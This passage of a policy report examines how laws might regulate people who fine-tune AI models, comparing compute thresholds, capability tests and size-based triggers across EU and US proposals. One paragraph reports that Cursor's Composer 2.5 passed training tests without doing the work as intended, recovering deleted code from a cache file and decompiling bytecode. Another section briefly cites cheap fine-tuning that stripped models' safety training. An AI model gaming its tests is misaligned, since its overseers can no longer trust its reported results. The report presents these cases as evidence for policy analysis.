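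The gains on public benchmarks were less even. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests fixing reported bugs in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. But Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on that benchmark with its own setup, which would leave Cursor a gain of less than one point. Cursor had trained Composer 2 in the scaffold used for the test, while Moonshot had not trained Kimi K2.5 in it, so part of the measured improvement probably comes from familiarity with the tools.

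The table compares the runs. The shares in the first three rows assume that the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and those for Zhang and colleagues' runs also assume chips of roughly H100 speed.

| Run | Base model | Score before and after | Share of base model's computation | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 23% to 42%, SWE-bench Verified | About 0.6% | No |
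| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2% to 60.2%, most of SWE-bench Verified | Under 0.1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, checked tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2% to 62.6%, most of SWE-bench Verified | Under 0.1% | No |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% to 61.3%, CursorBench | About 300% (company's claim) | Yes |

The gains are hard to compare across rows. It is probably easier to add 19 points to a model that fails three-quarters of the time than to one that is already good. CursorBench tasks are also much larger, with a typical reference solution that changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

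The table shows that a run can nearly double an agent's score with a small fraction of the compute in the EU threshold. It contains no example of a small run that brought an open model level with the best closed ones. The run that did so was enormous, and the one-third rule would cover it. Someone who cares mainly about the most capable models could reasonably see that as a success for the compute trigger.

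Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same Kimi K2.5 model and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total computation at 85%, nearly six times Moonshot's. Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch.

During Composer 2.5's training, the model also found ways to pass tests without doing the work as intended. In one case it reverse-engineered the format of a leftover cache file to recover a function that Cursor had deleted. In another it decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct a third-party software interface. Security researchers use both skills to look for weaknesses in programs. The model picked them up from ordinary programming exercises, but we can't infer from two anecdotes in a very large run how often smaller runs would produce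 something similar.

### Gains that fade and gains that the base model limits

Small runs can add less capability than their headline scores suggest, because a model may improve only on tasks that resemble its training. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on SWE-bench Pro, which uses different programming languages and a different scaffold from the training tasks. The base model scored 53.8%. After training on ordinary tasks it scored 53.5%, so its three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified did not carry over. The models trained on checked tasks scored 56.2%, a gain of 2.4 points, compared with 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

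These differences are fairly uncertain, because each set of tasks had only three training runs and scores varied by a point or two between runs. The ranges for the ordinary and checked tasks overlap on each benchmark separately. But when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every run on checked tasks gained more than every run on ordinary ones.

How much a small reinforcement learning run can add also depends on what the base model can already do. The procedure compares several attempts at the same task, so when they all fail there is nothing to reinforce. Together AI's developers had this problem with two other collections of training tasks, on which the model often failed every attempt and hardly improved. They had also tried starting from versions of the model trained on examples from Anthropic's more capable Claude models, but saw no improvement after 100 rounds of reinforcement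 learning.

When a model never solves a task, the base model's limits may be only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks in their ordinary training set had a test that rejected correct fixes. One task required the model to issue a warning to users, and the hidden test accepted only the original programmers' exact sentence, which the task description didn't include. A fine-tuner can therefore overcome part of an apparent limit by using better practice tasks, without any more computation.

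Cursor's technical report summarises the view of some researchers that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally, and seldom teaches it new ones. To test this, researchers can let the model try each task K times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the average score should rise while this "best-of-K" score stays flat.

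Cursor found that both scores rose throughout the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, which is evidence against the strong form of the view. But that training was very large and followed an additional stage of learning from code, so the result does not rule out that a six-day run mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues also point to earlier work in which rewarding answers at random improved some base models' maths scores. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so at least some of the measured gains must come from bringing out abilities the base model already had.

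Whether that distinction matters depends on the law's purpose. A criminal who gets a working attack on one attempt in two is more dangerous than one who gets it on one attempt in fifty, even if the model could in principle produce the attack before fine-tuning. The distinction matters more for deciding who should be responsible, because if the ability was already present, the upstream developer had a better chance of finding it before release.

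Switching to a better base model can also add more capability than a small fine-tuning run. In July 2025, DeepSWE's fine-tuning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score to 42%. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 57.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests before they trained it. The tests used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of bugs, and newer models may have seen some of the answers in their training data. Cursor mentions that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Even so, someone who waited seven months and downloaded the newer model probably got more capability than DeepSWE's developers got from $28,000 of computing time.

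### Small models and cheap harm

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open language models on six standard tests. The model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

He then estimated the computing power needed to run harmful campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the estimates on real cases, including the automated accounts that spread disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would have been enough for every campaign he studied, and he found such a system on sale second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

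Compute thresholds low enough to cover the harmful campaigns would also cover ordinary work such as predicting the structure of proteins, transcribing customer-service calls and filtering spam. Puri measured the computation behind these tasks and found that each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

Puri's estimates cover the computation needed to run models, so they apply to fine-tuning only indirectly. They also assume that small models are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which he acknowledges nobody has fully shown. The campaigns consist mostly of producing convincing text, voices and images, but an agent that breaks into networks needs other skills. He also notes that developers may have tuned their models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate how fast small models are improving.

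The fine-tuning runs overlap in the same way, however. To cover DeepSWE, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 33% to about half a per cent of the base model's computation. The rule would then also cover training on cleaned-up scientific text, which took 10% in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and training small models on explanations written by larger ones, which took about 2.5%. These runs improved scores too, but few people would think a better maths tutor should require registration and safety testing.

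### Compute as a first filter

Compute triggers still have the practical advantage that a fine-tuner can easily check them before training starts. Two engineers with the same records should also reach similar compute estimates, whereas they might disagree about whether a test had brought out a model's full ability.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for governing compute, which rests on three properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. It is quantifiable because it can be measured in FLOP. Nobody can count ideas or control copies of a downloaded file in the same way.

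The first two properties depend on scale. Sixty-four rented chips running for six days hardly stand out in a commercial data centre, and no export control will stop a company in Europe from renting them. Ansari points out that even for large runs, the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has an independent technical way to check them. He lists fine-tuning and distillation among the techniques that could get around the thresholds.

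Capability does rise with computation when developers otherwise train in the same way. Cursor tested this by training copies of a smaller open model on additional code, using three different amounts of computation, and then giving each copy the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had learned to predict code, the higher it scored afterwards. In Cursor's main run, prediction improved steadily with more training. Davidson and colleagues rely on the same relationship when they express a gain as an amount of extra training, which works only if extra training reliably improves scores.

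Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that the link between training computation and risk is too weak and changeable to base regulation on. In the summary of her position in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the link is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more computation does not always bring more risk. She also argues that computation thresholds ignore the capability people add when they use a model.

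The relationship between computation and capability changes over time. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell tenfold in a year. More training can also make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues tracked their models on a separate set of 100 bugs. The models trained on ordinary tasks scored 52.5% after 30 steps but 48.0% after 80, with more than twice the computation. The models trained on checked tasks scored 53.0% after 80 steps, so the choice of practice tasks mattered as well as the amount of training.

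Computation at the time of use also adds capability. DeepSWE fixed 42% of the bugs in one attempt. When it made 16 attempts and separate software chose the best, it fixed 59%. That added 17 points, nearly as much as the training had, and the extra attempts don't count towards any threshold. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts.

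People who defend thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that a threshold only has to pick out models that may be highly capable, which then need further checks. Ansari describes this as the common position in the literature. Pistillo and colleagues, whom he cites among the more sympathetic authors, want capability evaluations and monitoring after release as well as thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, which would deal with some of the drift over time.

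This is a good reply for models trained from scratch. A first filter works if it rarely misses a model that an evaluation would flag. Developers have so far needed enormous training runs to produce the most capable models, so a compute threshold misses few of them, and the models it catches unnecessarily can pass an evaluation and move on.

The reply is much weaker for fine-tuners. A derivative of a very capable base model can be dangerous however little compute its fine-tuner used, because most of its ability came from the base model. Under the one-third rule, such a derivative gets no closer look, and the rule is loosest for the strongest base models. DeepSWE's score almost doubled while its fine-tuning compute was nearly 60 times below that threshold.

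Apart from Cursor's, the runs above all used fairly small base models. None of them shows what 0.6% of the original computation would add to one of the strongest open-weight models, the case that should worry regulators most. Fine-tuning might add less there, because the original developer has already done a lot of agentic training. It might also add enough to make an agent reliable at attacks that the base model could complete only occasionally. Somebody would have to fine-tune such a model and test it to find out, and the fine-tuner's compute records would be of little help.

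## What capability triggers have been proposed, and what are the alternatives?

Williams and colleagues have proposed a rule specifically for people who modify someone else's model. It uses measured capability as one sign of risk. Most other proposals cover AI developers in general, so a legislature would have to adapt them for fine-tuners.

### Three questions for a fine-tuner

Ideally, Williams and colleagues would regulate a fine-tuner only if the modification probably raised risk to an unacceptable level and a duty on the fine-tuner would meaningfully reduce that risk. A law in those words would leave people guessing whether it applied to them, so the authors suggest asking three questions in order:

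1. Does the law already regulate the base model? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Did the fine-tuner significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the fine-tuner have other reasons to believe that the modification could have led to unacceptable risk? If so, the duties also apply.

The first question keeps the rule from covering models that lawmakers chose not to regulate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably risky after enough improvement. Their first question would exempt such a model from the rule.

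The question about safeguards covers fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training, which compute triggers miss almost entirely. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites another in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes notes that changes like these fall below the EU's threshold for a significant modification.

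Removing safeguards is a good proxy for risk if the base model could do serious harm once it stopped refusing requests. If it couldn't, the removal hardly matters, and Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption where the upstream developer has shown that the model lacks this capability. A regulator could check for removal fairly easily by giving the original and modified models the same harmful requests and comparing how often each refuses.

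The word "knowingly" is harder to apply. Safeguards sometimes weaken by accident, so somebody who weakened them on purpose could claim it was unintentional. A rule that ignored intent would be harder to evade, but it would also cover the accounting company if its bug-fixing exercises happened to make the model refuse less often.

An agent can also become dangerous with its safeguards intact, which is why the third question is there. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could list conditions that give a fine-tuner reason to believe the risk is unacceptable:

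- The upstream developer warned that this kind of modification could be too risky.
- The modified model is significantly more capable than the original on tasks used in high-risk domains.
- The modification used a substantial amount of compute, perhaps 10% of the figure that brings a base model within the law.

DeepSWE is a coding agent that cost about $28,000 to train. Its developers' exemption under the first question depends on which base models the law regulates. If the law regulates only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, they are exempt, because DeepSWE's base model took an estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the law regulates general-purpose models above 10²³ FLOP, 10% of that is 10²² FLOP, and DeepSWE's estimated 1.6 × 10²² exceeds it. The accounting company used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is still well below 10²².

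The capability condition is probably the best proxy for risk on the list, but Williams and colleagues leave open how large a gain must be and which tasks count. Training a model to repair software, for example, also builds some of the skills that attackers need. If repair counts as a high-risk task, the condition covers most people who train coding agents. If only hacking counts, fine-tuners have to run hacking tests to learn whether they are covered, and a rule based on what people have reason to believe gives them a motive not to run any. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable fine-tuner would have known, or by requiring a short test.

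A covered fine-tuner would have to register with the authority, describing the base model, the modifications and the intended use. It would also have to show either that its modification did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or running the model only in a restricted environment.

A fine-tuner could show that risk has not risen by arguing that the modification does not materially change the upstream developer's safety case. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons, backed by test results and other evidence, for believing that its system won't cause unacceptable harm when people use it as planned. The EU does not require one for ordinary general-purpose models, so the fine-tuner of such a model would often have nothing to compare against.

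### Why Williams and colleagues would begin elsewhere

Williams and colleagues do not recommend enacting these duties now. They would start with voluntary guidance, then put duties on upstream developers, and regulate fine-tuners only if harm from modified models continued.

Guidance needs no new legislation, and governments can use it to test requirements before making them compulsory. It might also influence how courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Under the suggested guidance, fine-tuners would choose base models that come with technical documentation and a channel for reporting incidents, and would assess the risk before deployment if they suspect a modification has increased it.

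Upstream developers come next because they usually have more money and expertise, and regulating them keeps the number of regulated organisations small. Williams and colleagues would require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Some already do part of this by fine-tuning their own models before release to see what others might achieve, or by building a margin into their safety assessments for later improvements.

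The argument for this order is weaker for open-weight models. The upstream duties that Williams and colleagues list include vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and revoking access, all of which require the developer to control the servers. They say that many of the upstream duties would be impractical for open models. Developers could still test likely modifications before release and warn against the risky ones.

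The plan to wait for evidence has a similar difficulty. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from downstream modifications "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a harm. They recommend investigating whether modified models were involved in incidents. Unless investigators can usually determine this, a small number of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that fine-tuners are doing little harm.

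### Designating a model in the EU

The EU's AI Act already has a trigger for its strictest duties that does not depend on compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A scientific panel can prompt this decision by sending the Commission a "qualified alert".

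Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset, the results of capability evaluations, and the model's reach in the EU market (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The entry on evaluations also covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, so the Commission could consider a model's skill at long, multi-step tasks.

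To use this power on a derivative, the Commission would probably have to make two findings. Because designation places duties on a model's provider, and most fine-tuners aren't providers, it would first have to find that the modification was significant enough to make the fine-tuner a provider. Its guidelines allow this in principle even if the modification used less than one third of the original compute. The Commission would then have to find that the derivative is comparable to the most advanced models. An agent that was unusually good at breaking into networks but ordinary at everything else might not meet that standard.

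The Commission could also designate the base model, which would put the duties on the upstream developer instead of the fine-tuner.

Because the Commission weighs several criteria case by case, a fine-tuner could hardly avoid classification by staying just under a threshold, but it couldn't work out in advance whether it would be covered. The Commission would also have to notice the derivative, and developers add about 200 Qwen derivatives a day to Hugging Face. Case-by-case classification therefore suits a few prominent models better than many small ones. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published outside studies to support such classifications, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities.

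### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month in which he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues divide possible thresholds into four kinds and compare each with a familiar rule from another field:

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping US workplace-injury records |
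| Cost | Compute used in training | US factories need an air-pollution permit above 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Accessible parts of children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny |

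Their main advice is to start with the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue makes sense. If they are worried about disruption from a model that millions of people depend on, they should count users. If they want to discourage misuse of a dual-use skill (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), they should measure how well the model performs on tests of that skill.

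The main concern with agentic fine-tuning is dual-use skills. A rule to address this would require anyone whose modified model scores above a set level on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to register the model and add safeguards. Unlike the EU's designation power, this rule would cover a model that was dangerous in one respect and mediocre in others. It would also leave out most harmless derivatives, if the test could distinguish skill at attacking software from skill at repairing it.

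Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious about putting such a rule into practice. Test results are available only after training, so they would trigger any duty about the training itself too late. A threshold also needs an agreed method of measurement. Laboratories can measure the lead in a toy, but it is unclear which AI evaluations are trustworthy enough for a legal threshold.

They also recommend measures that outsiders can check. If developers alone decide whether a rule applies to them, the rule may fail because most decide that it doesn't apply, a problem Bommasani and colleagues associate with an earlier AI policy in New York. This is a good reason to be wary of a trigger based on what a fine-tuner has "reason to believe". A test score for a published model is safer because outsiders can check it.

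### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it can automate either attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The "High" level for AI research requires, roughly, that a model help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

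The cybersecurity threshold could be a starting point for a law because it describes the harmful ability directly. But a regulator would have to define a reasonably well-defended target, and a small fine-tuner would need expert help to find out whether its agent could break into one. The research threshold is harder to adapt into law because it compares the model's help with the needs of one company's staff.

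These frameworks are company policies, so they bind only the companies that adopted them, and those companies can change them. Toh and Jain note that developers can classify their own models quickly, but without independent verification. Someone who fine-tunes an open model hasn't agreed to follow the upstream developer's framework. The upstream developer could put similar limits in its licence, but it would have to discover the breach and sue the fine-tuner. Two of the three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, prefer to keep their most advanced models closed, so their frameworks mostly govern models that the public can't download.

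Toh and Jain would have independent bodies assign AI systems to access tiers. They would sort systems by capability, by the domain in which people use them, by their declared purpose and safety record, and by autonomy, which they rate on a five-level scale:

- Level 0: the system only responds to direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints.
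- Level 3: it works for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment.

A system goes into the highest tier that any of the four measures indicates. Levels 3 and 4 push it towards the top tier, where the weights would not be publicly downloadable. The proposal mainly concerns who may have access to a system, but a regulator could use the same scale to trigger duties.

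The levels partly describe how someone has set up the model. If a programmer at the accounting company approves each step of a repair, the bug-fixer is at about level 2. If the company lets it work overnight and change the live software, it is at level 3 with the same weights. A trigger based on these levels would therefore reveal little about the fine-tuning. It would also be easy to evade, since a fine-tuner could publish the model with instructions to keep a human in charge, and it would cover many harmless automation tools. It makes more sense as a rule for businesses that deploy agents than for people who train them.

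### Capability thresholds in American proposals

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 goes furthest towards basing a threshold on cyber capabilities. It directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities by 1 August and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

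A secret test keeps developers from training their models on the answers. But a fine-tuner can't use it to check its own model, and the agencies are unlikely to test thousands of derivatives from strangers. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a small fine-tuner could ignore it.

Two bills would add compulsory duties. One, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Department of Commerce designate models that meet capability thresholds, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain discoveries, including capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. The bill therefore treats cyber skill and a form of autonomy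 as things to report, and leaves Commerce to set the thresholds.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review covered models for serious cyber and weapons capabilities before release, and to review them again after "substantial modifications", before they are deployed. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

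The phrase "substantial modifications" matters most for fine-tuners. It most naturally refers to updates by the model's own developer. If Commerce decided that it also covered other people's changes, a small company that modified a covered open model might have to give the NSA its model and training information and wait up to two months. Handling many such derivatives would also be a heavy burden for the agency.

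Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them. Democrats will take control of both chambers that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's AI policy is not yet clear.

### Regulating by developer size, by use, or not at all

Other American proposals concentrate on large companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, manage severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside review. Its sponsors say that these obligations depend on the developer's size, and the bill's thresholds support that, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that they would depend on what a system can do. According to a summary from the Office of Rep.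 Lori Trahan (2026), a developer is "large" if it has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of the kinds of spending the bill counts. For "very large" developers, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same month, would combine thresholds of $100 million of computing power and $500 million of annual AI revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

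Size triggers are easy to measure, and a company can't easily hide hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue. They put the duties on organisations that can afford testers and lawyers, which matters to anyone who fears that heavy rules would drive small firms out of the market. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk comes almost entirely from the largest developers could reasonably accept that smaller ones are exempt.

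The gap includes nearly all the fine-tuners in this debate. Bommasani and colleagues oppose generic size thresholds because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Such thresholds can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act avoid that problem by adding tests of AI spending or AI revenue.

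*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent checks of AI companies, defines frontier AI as any general-purpose system at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The paper notes that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending. Its definition keeps up with progress without anyone amending a threshold, but it works badly for derivatives. If a strong open model qualifies, so does nearly every copy of it, including one merely compressed to run on a laptop.

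Use-based duties depend on what people do with a model, so they don't require measuring the model. The law can require anyone who uses AI for hiring or medical decisions to meet certain standards, and breaking into a network is a crime whether or not the intruder used AI. Supporters can reasonably argue that use is a better guide to harm than training, because the same coding agent can repair software for one person and attack it for another. Under this approach, the accounting company would have duties related to the quality and security of its product, but none for fine-tuning itself.

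Use-based rules work well for businesses that operate openly, but they do much less to stop a dangerous model from spreading, because they apply too late. Someone who publishes a modified model may never use it, and those who download it for an attack won't declare their purpose.

Governments could also rely on tort law instead of creating new duties. Under tort law, people who carelessly cause harm can be made to pay for it. Williams and colleagues see advantages in this approach, because courts can deal with risks that nobody predicted and careful fine-tuners don't have to fill in forms about harms that never happen. But victims may find it hard to prove what a developer did wrong, and legal doctrine develops slowly.

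Gomes adds that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. He argues that if governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that regulators can't see. He cites indirect evidence, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million of advanced chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows how fine-tuners would react to a duty to register. His argument is stronger against bans and heavy approval procedures than against a short online form.

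The table shows how five of these triggers apply to three cases, on the assumption that the strong open model could already do serious harm before anyone removed its safeguards.

| Trigger | Accounting company's bug-fixer | Strong open model with safeguards removed | Cursor's Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute (EU) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, on Cursor's figures |
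| Three questions (Williams and colleagues) | Not covered if the law regulates only the most advanced models | Covered if the law regulates the base model | Probably covered if the law regulates the base model |
| Score on a cyber test | Covered only above the set score | Covered if the base model was above the set score | Depends on its score |
| Within a year of the best models (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Probably not covered | Covered if the base model qualifies | Probably covered |
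| Developer's revenue or spending | Not covered | Covered only if a large developer did it | Depends on Cursor's finances |

The compute and size triggers miss the second case, in which somebody spends a few hundred dollars and publishes a capable model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The cyber score trigger covers it only because the base model already scored above the threshold.

### A cheap sign followed by a test

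A law can combine triggers, using one that is easy to measure to decide who must take a capability test and then attaching the heavier duties to the result. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, has this structure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Department of Energy would have to evaluate any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its release. Congress would have to approve any change to that figure.

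Bommasani and colleagues accept compute as an initial filter, but a compute filter misses small fine-tuning runs. Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, mentions two other ways to stay under a compute threshold: reusing components of other models and expanding an existing model. A first filter for fine-tuners therefore needs signs other than compute.

The proposals above contain several that would be easy to check. Together they could produce a rule like this:

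1. The regulator publishes a list of base models that are already strong at cyber tasks or long autonomous work. Fine-tuners of other models have no duties.
2. A fine-tuner of a listed model registers if it altered the safeguards, made a change that the upstream developer had warned about, or trained the model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools.
3. A registered fine-tuner runs a short screening test.
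4. Only a model that passes a set score needs a full assessment and, if necessary, new safeguards.

Before it started training, the fine-tuner would know whether the first two steps applied, unless it damaged the safeguards by accident. A fairly broad group would have to register, but only a small one would need the expensive assessment.

Suppose there are 10,000 derivatives of listed models and ten of them are dangerous. If the signs in the second step pick out 5% of the harmless models and nine of the ten dangerous ones, about 509 models need the screening test. If the test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models and finds eight of the nine dangerous ones, about 58 models need a full assessment. The regulator avoids more than 9,900 full assessments but misses two dangerous models, one at each step.

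These numbers are illustrative and assume that people answer honestly. Somebody who intends to sell a hacking agent will not register, and may never publish it. Two-step rules therefore mainly find models whose well-meaning makers don't realise they are dangerous. A regulator could also catch some dishonest fine-tuners by testing a sample of unregistered models from public hubs.

The list of base models would also have to stay current, because a better training method may later make an unremarkable model dangerous. A short list limits the burden but has the same weakness as the first of Williams and colleagues' three questions.

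Regulators in other industries grade modifications by their effect. Williams and colleagues describe how EU and UK drug regulators require only notification for minor changes to an approved medicine, but require approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. In aviation, a change is minor if it does not appreciably affect characteristics such as an aircraft's weight, balance or structural strength. Engineers can often calculate in advance how a new part will affect an aircraft's balance. There is no known way to do this for fine-tuning, so someone has to train the model and test it to find out whether the change was minor.

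## Should a trigger look at the level a model reaches or at the change the fine-tuner made?

A capability trigger can be a level rule, which would cover anyone whose finished model scores above a set line, or a change rule, which would cover anyone whose modification raised the score by more than a set amount. The EU's legal test is a change rule because it depends on whether a modification significantly changed the model, while most American proposals for cyber thresholds are level rules.

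### Who each rule covers

Suppose a regulator has a cyber test scored from 0 to 100. Its level rule covers models that score at least 60, and its change rule covers fine-tuning that raises a model's score by at least 15 points. The table applies these rules to four fine-tuners, along with a third rule that requires both conditions.

| Base model and modification | Score before and after | Level rule | Change rule | Both required |
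|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, raised a long way | 10 to 35 | No | Yes | No |
| Strong model, nudged over the line | 57 to 62 | Yes | No | No |
| Strong model, already over the line and hardly changed | 75 to 76 | Yes | No | No |
| Strong model, raised a long way | 50 to 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The change rule gives a poor result for the weak model. It places duties on the fine-tuner for improving the model a great deal, even though an attacker would still do better with an unmodified strong model. DeepSWE is now roughly in this position for software repair, since a smaller and newer open model outscored it without any fine-tuning.

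The level rule covers the fine-tuner who raised a model's score from 57 to 62. This person published a model above the threshold when the base model was below it, though a duty may seem harsh for a gain of five points. The upstream developer is partly responsible too, since it released a model that needed only a small improvement to cross the threshold. A light duty on the fine-tuner, such as registering the model and checking its safeguards, seems fair.

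The level rule is hardest to defend when the model was already above the threshold before fine-tuning. It would cover someone who taught the model to write better Finnish, even though the original is just as dangerous and anyone can download it. If the skill itself is the problem, the upstream developer is the right person to ask about it. Someone who removes the model's safeguards is the exception. The score may stay at 75, so a measure of changed capability would miss the removal, and the law needs a separate question about safeguards, like the one Williams and colleagues propose.

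Requiring both conditions exempts the fine-tuners of the weak model and the barely changed one, but it also exempts someone who takes a model from 59 to 73. A regulator could instead cover a model above the line if the fine-tuner either moved it across the line or raised it by at least 15 points. The level would then determine whether anyone should have duties, and the change would help determine who. This rule covers the second and fourth rows of the table and someone who takes a model from 62 to 90, but not the other two fine-tuners in the table.

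The drawback of measuring the change is that the regulator also needs a score for the base model, and the difference between the two scores contains the errors of both. It would help if the regulator or the upstream developer published the base model's score once for all fine-tuners to use.

### Profiles of four abilities

The gain on a single cyber test is easy to calculate, but a law about general-purpose models may need a broader measure of change. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer several in a Joint Research Centre study, which is an outside study and doesn't represent the Commission's view. They don't set a threshold, which they regard as mostly a policy choice that may require data they did not have on how many altered models each option would cover.

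They prefer to compare capability profiles. A companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, explains how to construct one. It starts from a list of 14 abilities and keeps four:

- attention and search, meaning finding the relevant items in a mass of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
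- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The testers have a language model rate how much of each ability every question in a large set demands. The existing set has more than 16,000 questions. They then give the questions to the model they are testing. To measure its reasoning, for example, they discard questions that demand more of some other ability than of reasoning, and group the rest by how much reasoning each one demands. The model's reasoning level is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

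Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating these levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question. On that scale, a model that gains 0.3 levels can answer questions that about half as many people can answer, and one that gains 0.9 can answer questions that about an eighth as many can. The top of the scale is hard to calibrate because confirming that a question is at level 5 would take roughly 100,000 people.

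Once the regulator has profiles for the base model and the derivative, it needs to turn the differences between them into a single number. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two main options. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences across all abilities, whether they are gains or losses. The maximum distance is the largest single difference.

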